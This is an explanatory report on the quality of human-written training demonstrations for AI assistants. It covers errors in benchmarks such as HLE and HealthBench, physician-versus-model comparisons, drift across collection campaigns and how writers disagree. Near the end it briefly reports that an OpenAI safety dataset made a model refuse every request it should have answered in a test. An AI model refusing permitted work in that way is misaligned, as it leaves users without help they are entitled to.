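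The faults in the SQL collections are harder to dismiss because both collections had already been reviewed. BIRD's creators had people work on the examples independently before an expert looked at them. Spider 2.0's creators corrected 45% of their examples in a first round of checks and only 5% in a second, so they might reasonably have thought that few errors remained. Jin and Zhu later had an AI agent run test queries against each database and report anything suspicious. Two of the researchers independently checked every report, upholding 83% for BIRD and 89% for Spider 2.0-Snow, then looked for similar faults by hand. Their count includes ambiguous questions, so a fault does not always mean a false answer.

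A demonstration usually includes an explanation as well as an answer, and the explanations in HLE are more often faulty than the answers. Zhai and colleagues passed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the corrections concerned notation or explanations, and the uncertain items may be fine, so the 73% that did not pass unchanged should not all be counted as wrong. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass at first, 37% had a wrong answer and 66% had a faulty explanation. For biology and medicine, the figures were 38% and 66%. HLE is marked on the final answer alone, so a faulty explanation does not affect scores, but supervised fine-tuning would train a model to reproduce the whole explanation.

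Zhai and colleagues also found that AI models did much better on questions after correction. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on questions whose wording or answer the team had changed. This is only limited evidence for the corrections, because the team had used models' answers to help find the errors.

Specialists do much better on short statements within their field. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares the 1,135 physician-written grading criteria in HealthBench Professional, a medical test for AI models, with official guidelines. The criteria describe what a good response should contain. Of the 985 medical criteria, which exclude matters such as formatting, 28 (about 3%) contradict the guidelines, and another 67 do not appear in them. An AI model did most of the checking, with some human inspection. A criterion is much shorter than an answer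 to a patient, though, so a physician has fewer chances to make a mistake.

### Physicians' answers on HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench tests are the best-known attempt to compare specialists' written answers with those of AI models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes the first version, from 2025. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic health conversations and about 48,000 criteria, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses to grade the responses.

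OpenAI also had physicians write responses, some from scratch and some by editing its models' responses. Physicians could improve the responses of the September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians who wrote from scratch scored lowest. By April 2025, the unedited responses of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians' responses. The change reflects the models' rapid improvement, from a score of 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 0.60 for o3.

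The physicians could have scored low without writing more falsehoods, because the test also rewards completeness. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written summaries of medical search results. Of the 41,180 criteria that applied, 70% describe something a response should include and 30% something it should avoid. Physicians tend to write briefly. In *WHBench*, the experts' answers averaged 94 words, while AI models typically write 200 to 500. If a response is graded on twelve equally weighted criteria, all for things to include, and a physician's three correct sentences satisfy five of them, the physician scores 42% without having written anything false.

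The grading is imperfect too. *Does the Citation Matter?* compares GPT-4.1's grades with about 6,200 grades from physicians and reports an average F1 of 0.707, close to OpenAI's own figure of 0.709. GPT-4.1's grades therefore often differ from any one physician's, though according to The Decoder, physicians disagree with each other about as often. A more basic problem, which OpenAI acknowledges, is that doctors do not normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot.

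For HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, OpenAI gave physicians better conditions, with unlimited time, web access and questions in their own specialty. Becker's reports the scores in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*.

| Who or what wrote the responses | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
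| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

Hurry and unfamiliar subjects cannot explain the physicians' score on this test. They matched Gemini and outscored Grok, but scored well below OpenAI's product for doctors. That comparison calls for caution because OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models. But according to Wizwand's copy of the paper's abstract, the test contains about 3.5 times the usual share of conversations that were difficult for OpenAI's recent models, which should have lowered those models' scores.

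A third comparison depends less on a list of criteria. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians again wrote responses with unlimited time and the web but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians judged 3,500 responses. The panel rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians' on every quality it considered, including accuracy. It rated completeness separately, so length alone should not explain the result, although a thorough answer may also seem more accurate. The failures OpenAI mentions are mainly omissions, such as missing a warning sign or not asking the patient for more information. OpenAI was also announcing a product, but the three comparisons point the same way, and a developer can no longer assume that a physician working alone will write a better health demonstration than a current model.

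### Specialists against generalists

Specialists can do worse than an AI model without doing worse than other people. There is little evidence on how specialists compare with other people, and little of it concerns writing. In *Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users*, five medical experts compared AI models' explanations of laboratory results with answers from members of the public, and rated GPT-4's higher than the public's on all four criteria. Physicians have also done worse than AI models, but on other questions and under other scoring rules, so the two kinds of study cannot be compared to estimate the gap between physicians and the public.

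Other studies measure whether specialists can pick the right answer. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians*, users of the medical website Medscape answered 85% of 1,426 multiple-choice cases correctly, ranging from 83% in internal medicine to 93% in paediatrics. Choosing from four options is easier than writing an answer in one respect, because the correct answer is already listed. These scores also don't measure how many false details the same people would add when writing their own answers. Comparable figures for law are hard to find, even though developers recruit lawyers.

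The case for specialists therefore rests mostly on common sense, which is a reasonable guide here. A hospital pharmacist might doubt the slide about ampoules, but someone who has never worked in a pharmacy is unlikely to. Many of the errors in HLE are ones a generalist could not have made, because they would not have understood the question.

Specialists are expensive, however. Recruiters have advertised $400 an hour to attorneys. At that rate, a demonstration that takes 15 minutes, as *WebGPT*'s did, costs $100, and a set as large as Llama 2's 27,540 demonstrations would cost about $2.8 million before review. If each demonstration took four hours, the set would cost about $44 million.

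Specialists are hard to find, even for projects that can pay them. HealthBench covers 26 medical specialties, and a cardiologist is not much help with a dermatology question. Zhai and colleagues had teams of experts and still left 689 HLE questions unresolved, labeling each with the kind of specialist who might settle it.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, call it "unrealistic and uneconomical" to expect writers always to do well on tasks that need expertise or creativity. Their company, the Chinese developer Baichuan, instead collected well-written texts from public sources and derived prompts from them. For mathematics, it had a model expand existing reference solutions into detailed ones and told the model to treat each reference solution as 95% likely to be correct. Baichuan therefore expected some errors in its references, although the 95% was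 part of the instructions and not a measured accuracy.

Specialists' writing can also be hard for lay readers to use. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of ChatGPT4 and PaLM2's Response to Patient's Questions*, eye specialists and two AI models answered questions about macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The specialists' answers were brief and resembled an "incomplete and unfinished explanation", as in a consultation where the doctor is about to ask something else. A model tuned on such answers might give patients correct information but leave them unsure what to do about it. However, the same study suggests that specialists may be better at guessing what a patient means by an unclear question.

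Specialists seem most worth paying for when a generalist could not tell a good source from a bad one. But a careful generalist with the official leaflet may explain the common side effects of metformin just as well as a specialist, and may be easier for a patient to follow.

It would not be hard to test directly whether specialists make fewer factual mistakes. In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, clinicians answered 140 questions from the public, and a different panel of clinicians rated these answers alongside two models' answers without knowing the source of each. Researchers could add a group of generalists with web access and the same amount of time, and have the panel count false statements separately from omissions.

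## Why does the writing change during a collection campaign?

A specialist's answers in the tenth week of a collection campaign may differ from those in the first. Common causes of drift across a campaign are fatigue and habit, turnover among the writers, and revised guidelines. Each can shift average answer length in the same direction, but they produce different patterns when the lengths are broken down by writer and date.

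| Cause | Answers by any one writer | Who is writing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and habit | Grow shorter or more formulaic | The same people | Gradual, at a different pace for each writer |
| Turnover | Stay the same | Different people | Follows hiring and departures |
| Revised guidelines | Change for most writers at once | The same people | A step on a known date |

If writers start to paste in chatbot text, or if the prompts change, the effect can be mistaken for these changes. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors invent the prompts for OpenAI's first instruction-following model, and collected customers' prompts once that model was in use. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers'. If the customers' share of new prompts rose from zero to half, the average demonstration would grow from 38 tokens to 63 even if the writers didn't change.

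### Fatigue and habit

Tired writers take less care, and practised writers settle on a formula that reviewers accept. Most research on this concerns labelling, where people pick from a list, but *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied people who wrote. It analysed 5.4 million short image descriptions by 2,674 people over nine months, and about 830,000 questions and answers about images by 2,179 people over three months. All of them worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

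Hata and colleagues compared the early and late work of everyone who completed at least 100 tasks. Accuracy, judged by other workers' votes on whether each item was true, fell only slightly, from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions and from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers. The wording became more repetitive. Over two consecutive tasks, the share of bigrams that were distinct fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. Most people hardly changed, but about 7% of those writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions relied on sentences that would fit almost any picture. Because these sentences were still true, checking for accuracy would not have caught them.

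The study may understate fatigue among people who write demonstrations. A typical description was only about five words long, workers could stop whenever they liked, and the comparison left out anyone who quit before the hundredth task. A contractor with a quota of 15-minute answers has less freedom to rest. Web surveys are closer to that situation. Galesic and Bosnjak predicted in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality* that people would write shorter answers to open questions later in a survey, and Revilla and Hoehne (2020) report that they found this.

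Labelling campaigns can decline much more steeply. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly in batches of 500. They measured agreement with kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of labels that match and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Neither the length of a tweet nor the speed of labelling explained the decline.

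Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that two of the students were labelling without paying attention, because the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 to as much as 1.9. But a batch with fewer positive tweets could lengthen the runs by itself. If the three main labels came up in random order at the rates in the finished dataset, the average run would be about 1.6.

Timing had the strongest association with agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. But the first group contained 901 tweets, so the students were probably working side by side and could have conferred. Their labelling times were also furthest apart in the later batches, which ran into end-of-term deadlines, so the data cannot separate the effects of fatigue from those of scheduling.

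The nearest equivalent in demonstrations to a labeller giving the same label many times in a row is a writer reusing a stock opening or closing line in answer after answer. Writers can also save effort by writing less, which labellers can't do.

Practice can improve writing too. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people, including psychologists, teachers, parents and teenagers, analysed dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent. Among other tasks, they described in free text the speaker's intentions, the other person's reactions and the possible consequences. Everyone spent a week on 30 dialogues, two weeks on about 175 others, and a final week repeating the first 30.

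The second set of answers was more detailed than the first in 52% to 60% of cases, depending on the question, and less detailed in 31% to 35%. Psychologists and communication experts listed an average of 3.3 consequences, up from 2.3, while the other groups hardly changed. Descriptions of intentions became more formal, and descriptions of reactions became more casual. Average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 minutes to 5.9.

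Some of the extra detail may come from reading the same dialogues twice, or from a question-and-answer session after the first week, rather than from greater skill. Fatigue alone would have led to less detail, and participants did rate their workload as heavier at the end. When Markiewicz and colleagues tuned a model on the labels from each round, the later labels gave a slightly better score (0.275 against 0.268), but this difference means little with only about 140 training examples.

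### How consistent is one person?

A developer needs to know how much a person's answers normally vary before blaming fatigue for a difference between the early and late ones. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues asked 16 people to label 50 items in each of four language tasks, then label them again two weeks later. On average, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 67.5% to 81.5%. Earlier labellers had disagreed about all of these items, so people would probably be more consistent on ordinary ones. Two older studies that the paper reviews found that consistency falls as the time between labellings grows.

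How consistent people are with themselves depends heavily on the task. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes an expert who corrected the grammatical analysis of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision about repeated phrases at least 99% of the time, weeks or months apart, though the paper acknowledges that formulaic phrases are the easiest place to be consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the first. But in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description* (2026), where people tagged errors in Italian descriptions of video clips twice, their self-agreement (kappa) was 0.66 for English-sounding wording and only 0.19 for a missing name.

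Knowing the guidelines well does not guarantee consistency. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert's agreement across rounds, measured by kappa, was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where the segments began, but between 0.17 and 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had devised them.

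Two people's standards can also shift together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people who had barely agreed at first scored 250 texts a second time. The correlation between their new scores was 0.678, higher than the correlation between either person's old and new scores. The sample included texts on which they had differed by more than 50 points, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat even if their standards had not changed. But comparing people only with each other would show better agreement without revealing the change in standards.

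A repeat test needs adapting for people who write answers, which none of these people did. Writers will not produce the same words twice, and a word-for-word match after two months might mean copying. A reviewer can instead compare decisions, such as whether the answer includes a warning, refuses part of the request or uses a list. Repeat tests are rare even for labels. Abercrombie and colleagues found them in only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec interviewed ten researchers about their labelling projects for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), and one doubted that anyone had ever run such a test.

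### Turnover

Turnover can change a dataset even if no individual writer changes how they write. Suppose one group of writers averages 120 words an answer and another averages 220. If the second group's share of the answers grows from 10% to 60%, the overall average rises from 130 words (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 220) to 180 (0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 220). A manager who saw only the overall average might tell everyone to write less, including the people who already average 120 words. Longer answers also count for more in training, so the second group's influence exceeds its share of the answers. When it writes 60% of the answers, it supplies 73% of the words.

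Turnover can also hide fatigue. If everyone's answers shrank by a fifth over the same period, to 96 and 176 words, the overall average would still rise, from 130 to 144. To separate the two effects, let $s_g$ be group $g$'s share of the answers and $m_g$ its average length. The change in the overall average $m$ is

$$\Delta m=\sum_g \bar m_g\,\Delta s_g+\sum_g \bar s_g\,\Delta m_g,$$

where $\Delta$ means the change between two dates and a bar means the average of the two dates. The first sum is the effect of turnover, here +45 words, and the second is the effect of people writing differently, here −31.

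Later recruits can perform worse than earlier ones. *What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) describes a project that recruited people in stages to find paraphrases in news interviews. Those who joined later passed fewer quality checks during training and took longer. The researchers could not explain the difference, and recruited everyone at once for their later studies. Turnover can also be abrupt, as when Nigerian workers lost access to Remotasks.

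Strict quality checks can cause turnover with little effect on how carefully people work. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned people to an image-checking task with a pass mark of either 70% or 96%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% at both pass marks, whether or not people could see their scores. But of the 267 people who could see their scores and needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it.

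### Revised guidelines

Guidelines change because early demonstrations expose cases that nobody foresaw. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project and changed the information they recorded about each prompt, so some records lack fields that others have. They prioritized helpfulness in the training data but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so contractors judged the model by a different standard from the one its examples followed. They give no figures for how much the demonstrations changed.

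Revising the guidelines can leave old and new answers in conflict. Suppose the first version requires every medical answer to end with advice to see a doctor, and the second allows this only when there is a specific reason. If 6,000 of 10,000 medical demonstrations were written before the change, a model that matches how often the advice appears in the data will add it to at least 60% of its medical answers at a temperature of 1, and to nearly all of them at a temperature near zero.

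### Detecting drift

To detect drift, a project should record the writer's ID, the date, the type of prompt and the version of the guidelines in force for each demonstration. Software can then track rolling statistics over each writer's latest 50 answers, such as average length, most common openings and share of repeated bigrams. It can also calculate these figures each week for the whole project.

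A control chart, a tool from factory inspection, helps to tell real changes from chance. Suppose a writer's answers in the first month have an average length $\mu$ of 120 words and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 40, and the writer produces $n=25$ answers a week. Nearly all weekly averages should then lie within

$$\mu\pm\frac{3\sigma}{\sqrt n}=120\pm 24,$$

or between 96 and 144 words. Chance alone would put about one week in 370 outside these limits, so a project with 40 writers could expect a false alarm roughly every nine weeks.

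This chart is slow to catch small shifts. If the writer's true average slipped to 108 words, only about one weekly average in 15 would fall below 96. A cumulative chart catches small shifts sooner by adding up the shortfalls. Each week, the software subtracts that week's average from 116 and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets drop below zero. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 40, the chart will catch the slip to 108 in about six weeks.

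Charts of answer length over time are misleading if the prompts also change, so a project also needs to repeat some prompts throughout. *The Medical Scribe* (2020) describes a labelling project in which experienced staff labelled three to five reference conversations, and the project scored everyone else against them during work on the training set. Written answers have no single reference to match, but a reviewer can judge which of two answers to the same prompt, one early and one late, is better without seeing the dates.

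*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeat tests take time and money and can encourage carelessness. Writers given the same prompt twice may also remember it and, like the participants in Markiewicz and colleagues' study, add detail the second time. A project can avoid these problems by giving each writer every reference prompt only once, in a randomly chosen week. It then gets early and late answers to the same prompt from different people.

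### Recalibrating writers and repairing old answers

The right remedy depends on the cause. Harvey and colleagues recommend feedback or retraining for people who do not follow clear instructions, and better instructions where the existing ones are ambiguous. In their interviews, four of the ten researchers blamed fatigue for honest mistakes. Shorter shifts may reduce those mistakes more than retraining would.

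In recalibration, writers respond to the same few prompts, compare the results with agreed examples and discuss the differences. It is useful after a revision and whenever new people join. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes the usual practice in labelling of testing newcomers on items with known answers. If they do badly, the project retrains them or, preferably, improves the guidelines.

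This helps with future answers but leaves the old ones unchanged. Stollenwerk and Wallerö (2023), in *Text Annotation Handbook*, advise correcting all earlier data whenever the guidelines change. That is often practical for labels. In *The Causal News Corpus* (2022), a curator picked out earlier examples that a major change might affect and discussed them with the labellers, who changed 33 labels. Rewriting 6,000 demonstrations at 15 minutes each would take 1,500 hours, although deleting a stock sentence about seeing a doctor would take far less.

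Old answers can stay if they still meet the new guidelines. *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2019) describes a project that revised its labels halfway through a round, but only in ways that kept earlier work valid, such as merging narrow categories into a broader one. If the guidelines once required numbered steps and now make them optional, the old answers don't need to change. A developer also doesn't need to discard answers just because the writers have changed, but might limit how much of the set comes from one group.

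Answers that break a new rule need to be rewritten or dropped. Rewriting makes sense when the prompt is rare or the answer contains expensive expertise, and dropping when newer demonstrations cover the same material. Dropping everything written before a certain date is risky, because the early weeks may contain most of the prompts on some subject.

Sometimes a targeted addition to the data is enough to fix a problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes an OpenAI training set in which safety comparisons made up only 1% of the data but led the model to refuse, in a test, every request it should have answered. The team fixed this with a hand-written list of about 50 refusals. The fault came from an imbalance in the data rather than revised instructions, but according to the paper, changing the instructions for human data may mean discarding data or a long new round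 of collection.

A developer could also keep the answers written under both the old and new guidelines, label each training prompt with its guideline version, and put the latest version's label in the prompt when the model is in use. This would need testing first, because Chen and colleagues' shared models mostly failed to follow a similar label that named the writer to imitate.

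## What if competent writers disagree about the ideal answer?

Rested, well-trained writers working from up-to-date guidelines can still disagree about the best answer. The two writers in the metformin example disagreed about whether to mention a rare but deadly side effect.

Such disagreements are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of model responses. In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, people disagreed about which response was better, and at least one had a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the causes, allowing several for each pair. Mistakes in a response contributed to 14% of the sampled disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, while length contributed to 38% and 44%.

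### Five sources of disagreement

The database, necklace and video game prompts in this table come from Zhang and colleagues' data, and the other two are hypothetical.

| Source | Prompt | How two competent answers differ | What better guidelines can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | Pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database) | One describes itself as a server; the other shows a command line and waits | Tell writers to ask, or to state their assumption |
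| Gap in the guidelines | Correct the spelling in an essay that also gives a wrong date | One corrects only the spelling; the other points out the date too | Remove the disagreement, once someone notices the gap |
| Taste | Is a gold or silver necklace a better gift? | One takes 356 words, the other 53 | Settle length and layout, but not wit or charm |
| Values | Suggest ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | One refuses; the other helps | Make the answers uniform without changing anyone's mind |
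| Uncertain facts | Does glucosamine help with arthritis of the knee? | One says it may help a little; the other says no | Require writers to describe the uncertainty |

Gaps in the guidelines are the easiest of these to fix, but a brief rule may not be enough. For *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked 60 people to label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement (kappa) was 0.20 among the twenty who gave their personal opinion, 0.15 among the twenty who had a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 among the twenty who had detailed guidelines. People with only the definition seem to have filled its gaps with their own views, since they disagreed about much the same tweets as the personal opinion group.

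Guidelines help less when a prompt is ambiguous, because the writers are in effect answering different questions. Adding the missing information to the prompt may work better. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a response met a criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For some of the prompts, physicians had separately labelled the type of uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 13.2% for prompts with no uncertainty and 28.0% for those with missing context or unclear phrasing.

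If adding the missing details brought the second rate down to the first, disagreement across all these prompts would fall from about 19% to 13%. That gain would be worthwhile, but most of the disagreement would remain. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

When the only uncertainty was medical, the disagreement rate was 13.4%, almost the same as for prompts with no uncertainty. This surprising result may arise because physicians who disagree about glucosamine can still agree that a response should describe the evidence as mixed. Writers who have to answer yes or no might disagree more.

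Disagreements about values are harder to deal with. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI responses to messages about mental health, rating each from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They shared a detailed scoring guide and had spent 90 minutes practising with it and discussing their differences. One quality was how clear a response was about the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the responses a 2, mainly because so few explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that this colleague gave a 4.

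Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement cannot resolve such a conflict. That is probably true of the psychiatrists' beliefs, but one sentence in the scoring guide on whether a response needs the reminder would have brought their scores much closer together, although it would have meant overruling one of them.

The sources of disagreement can also combine. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

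### Measuring agreement between texts

A developer can find out how much its writers disagree by giving several of them the same prompts and comparing their answers. Kappa is poorly suited to this comparison because it counts matching labels, and two written answers almost never match. *What Comes Next?* (Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues, 2023) compared texts people wrote in response to the same input. Translations of the same sentence were fairly similar, but many pairs of replies to the same conversation had no words in common. The conversation data may overstate the variety, because some people wrote several replies to the same conversation and could have made them different on purpose.

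Krippendorff's alpha can handle texts because it uses distances instead of matches:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$, the observed disagreement, is the average distance between two answers to the same prompt. $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, estimate it as the average distance between answers to different prompts. Alpha is 1 if all answers to the same prompt are identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different prompts.

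With labels, the distance is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. With texts, it can be any sensible measure of how different they are, such as the share of their words that have no match in the other text. Suppose two writers answer two prompts:

| Prompt | Writer A | Writer B |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt? | Use salt and cold water. | Use vinegar and cold water. |
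| How do I stop a hinge squeaking? | Put some oil on it. | Oil the hinge and wipe. |

The two answers about wine contain ten words in total, and two of these ("salt" and "vinegar") have no match, so the distance is 0.2. The answers about the hinge share only "oil", so eight of the ten words have no match and the distance is 0.8. The average of these two distances, $D_o$, is 0.5. There are four ways to pair an answer about wine with one about the hinge. Two of these pairs share no words, so their distance is 1, and the other two share only "and", so their distance is 0.8. The average over the four pairs, $D_e$, is 0.9. Alpha is therefore $1-0.5/0.9$, or about 0.44.

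However, the writers disagree about the wine and agree about the hinge, which is the reverse of the result from word count. A better distance might be 0 if two answers recommend the same remedy and 1 if they do not. That gives 1 for the wine, 0 for the hinge and 1 for every pair of answers to different prompts, so alpha is 0.5. This is close to the alpha from word count, even though the disagreement is now in the wine answers instead of the hinge answers.

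The choice of distance can also change alpha a lot. Braylan and colleagues tried four distances on the same Japanese-to-English translations, and alpha ranged from 0.17 to 0.45. These values are all below 0.667, the lowest that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested accepting, though he did not expect that threshold to suit data like these. Braylan and colleagues still considered the translations reasonable. Part of the problem is that alpha compares averages, while good translations of one sentence can differ widely and still be much closer to each other than to translations of another sentence.

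They propose a different measure, the share of same-sentence pairs that are closer together than about 95% of different-sentence pairs. On the same translations, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.90. This measure is easier to interpret, but it is a weak test for demonstrations, because an answer that wrongly lists low blood sugar among metformin's common side effects is still far closer to a correct answer about metformin than to one about wine stains.

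A developer would probably learn more by recording particular decisions, such as whether each answer refuses or gives a warning, and which remedy it recommends. Kappa can measure how well writers agree on these decisions.

### Agreement in ranking and in writing

Most published agreement figures for assistant data come from people judging answers rather than writing them, because agreement between judges is much easier to measure. Ouyang and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT, their tuned version of GPT-3, are the best known. The contractors who produced its training data agreed with each other about model outputs 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time.

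Ouyang and colleagues call these rates quite high, and OpenAI's own researchers agreed only about 73% of the time when comparing summaries in an earlier study. But two people guessing at random between two options would agree half the time, so 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

People also agree more often when the options differ more. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient people on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Taking the most common choice of three people raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that contractors agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries, where guessing would have given 25%.

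None of these figures measures how similar the judges' own answers would be. Judges can agree that a false answer is worse than a true one even if they would have written very different answers themselves. They can also disagree about which of two equally good answers is better, despite being likely to write nearly the same answer. Ranking also leaves out anything missing from both answers, such as a warning that one of the judges would have added.

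Even changing how people judge responses can change what they disagree about. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge model responses in 720 conversations. Each student scored individual responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two responses to each conversation. Two students judged each item. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.48 for individual scores and 0.43 for choices, so choosing was no more reliable than scoring.

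But the two formats produced disputes over largely different items. Dsouza and Kovatchev measured the overlap between the most disputed items in each format at 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items. Individual students were also inconsistent, making the choice implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, so stricter guidelines might have produced more consistent results.

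*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) comes closer to testing writing. Graders were given the same business case and reference solution, and each wrote their own list of marking criteria. The lists averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's lists for the same question differed in length by 3.6 criteria on average. In a later comparison with AI-written lists, the graders rated 96% as either strongly aligned or different but still valid. People can therefore write different things and still accept an alternative, which a test of agreement in ranking would not show.

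### How much do experts agree?

Expert judges sometimes agree with each other no more than contractors do. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experienced professionals compared AI models' work with that of human experts. They agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of two judges declared a tie. Judges who picked at random among a win, a loss and a tie would have scored about 56%.

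Agreement seems to depend more on the task than on expertise. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI on professional tasks, experts agreed 99.8% of the time because the criteria were factual checks, such as whether a calculated value was correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), agreement among physicians had an average alpha of 0.60 when they judged whether answers were correct, but only 0.21 when they rated how difficult the questions were.

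The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study agreed least. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between responses. It ranged from 0.09 for clarity about the limits of an AI to 0.30 for active listening. Alpha for clarity about an AI's limits was −0.20, which they take as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others scored it low. A steady gap between a strict and a lenient judge can also push alpha below zero, even if both rank the responses in the same order. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such gaps are in the profession.

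### Should a developer fix one standard?

Röttger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with disagreement and recommend choosing one deliberately. In the prescriptive approach, the developer writes down a single standard and asks everyone to follow it, even if they disagree with it. In the descriptive approach, the developer asks people for their own views and keeps the differences. They argue that neither approach is better for every purpose, but that data collected without choosing one may not suit the purposes of either.

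The case for a single standard is mainly practical. A company that wants its model to treat similar requests alike needs demonstrations that do so. A single standard also makes disagreement a useful warning that someone has misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear. A reviewer and a writer who disagree can check the written standard, and other people can read it and object.

The most serious objection is that a uniform dataset can be uniformly wrong or one-sided without anyone noticing, because everyone agrees. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the marking criteria for AI judges made them agree more with each other but no more with people. In a preliminary check, two judges both passed a response made up entirely of follow-up questions, even though the criterion they were applying forbids such questions. Human writers can also share a mistake,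 and guidelines may require them to. On contested issues, a single standard can remove a minority's view from the data and leave no sign that it existed.

Supporters of a single standard can reply that letting writers follow their own views isn't neutral either, because the model then reflects the views of whichever contractors happened to get each prompt. Outsiders also have no written rule to criticise. A single standard can avoid taking sides if it requires writers to set out the main positions on a contested issue, or to say that trials of glucosamine have had conflicting results.

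### The case for keeping disagreement

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) uses the German word for an end in itself in its title. It argues that human label variation, meaning legitimate disagreement as opposed to mistakes such as misreading the instructions, reflects the diversity of human values and is worth preserving even when it does not improve a model's accuracy.

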